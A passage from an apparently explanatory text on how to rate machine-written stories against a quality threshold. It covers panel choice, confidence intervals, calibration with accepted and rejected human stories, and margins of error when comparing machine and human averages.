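The researcher should choose the panel before seeing any scores, decide how to weight its members, and keep it the same for every system, including the version and prompt of each model rater. The researcher should also average readers' scores and models' scores separately. A claim about readers in general needs dozens of readers, and the lower end of the 95% interval should be above the threshold. With three readers and the standard deviations used above, the average would have to reach about 4.6 to safely pass a threshold of 4. An average of 3.8 or 4.2 from such a panel doesn't show whether the average among readers in general would be above 4.

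The most useful addition is a set of human stories whose quality has already been judged, mixed in with the machine stories and rated by the same people without the writers' names. If the threshold means "good enough to print", these could be stories that the magazine has accepted and stories that it has rejected, as long as the raters don't already know them. If the rejected stories also average more than 4, the panel is too lenient for a pass to show that a system's stories are good enough to print. If the accepted stories average only 3.6, the panel is stricter than the magazine, and a system that averages 3.8 may be good enough despite failing.

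The machine stories can also be compared directly with the human stories. Suppose each of the 100 readers in the earlier example scores three human stories and three machine stories, from sets of 100 each. The readers' severity cancels out, and the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 0.21, or somewhat more if readers differ in how much they like machine writing. If the machine stories average 4.2 and the accepted human stories 4.1, the machine stories pass the threshold. But the difference of 0.1 is within the margin of error, so it is not good evidence that the machine stories are better than what the magazine already prints.

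Even strong evidence that a system's average rating is above a threshold of 4 doesn't show that every story is above it. If the stories have a true average of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, more than a third of them are below 4, and someone still has to read the stories to find out which ones.
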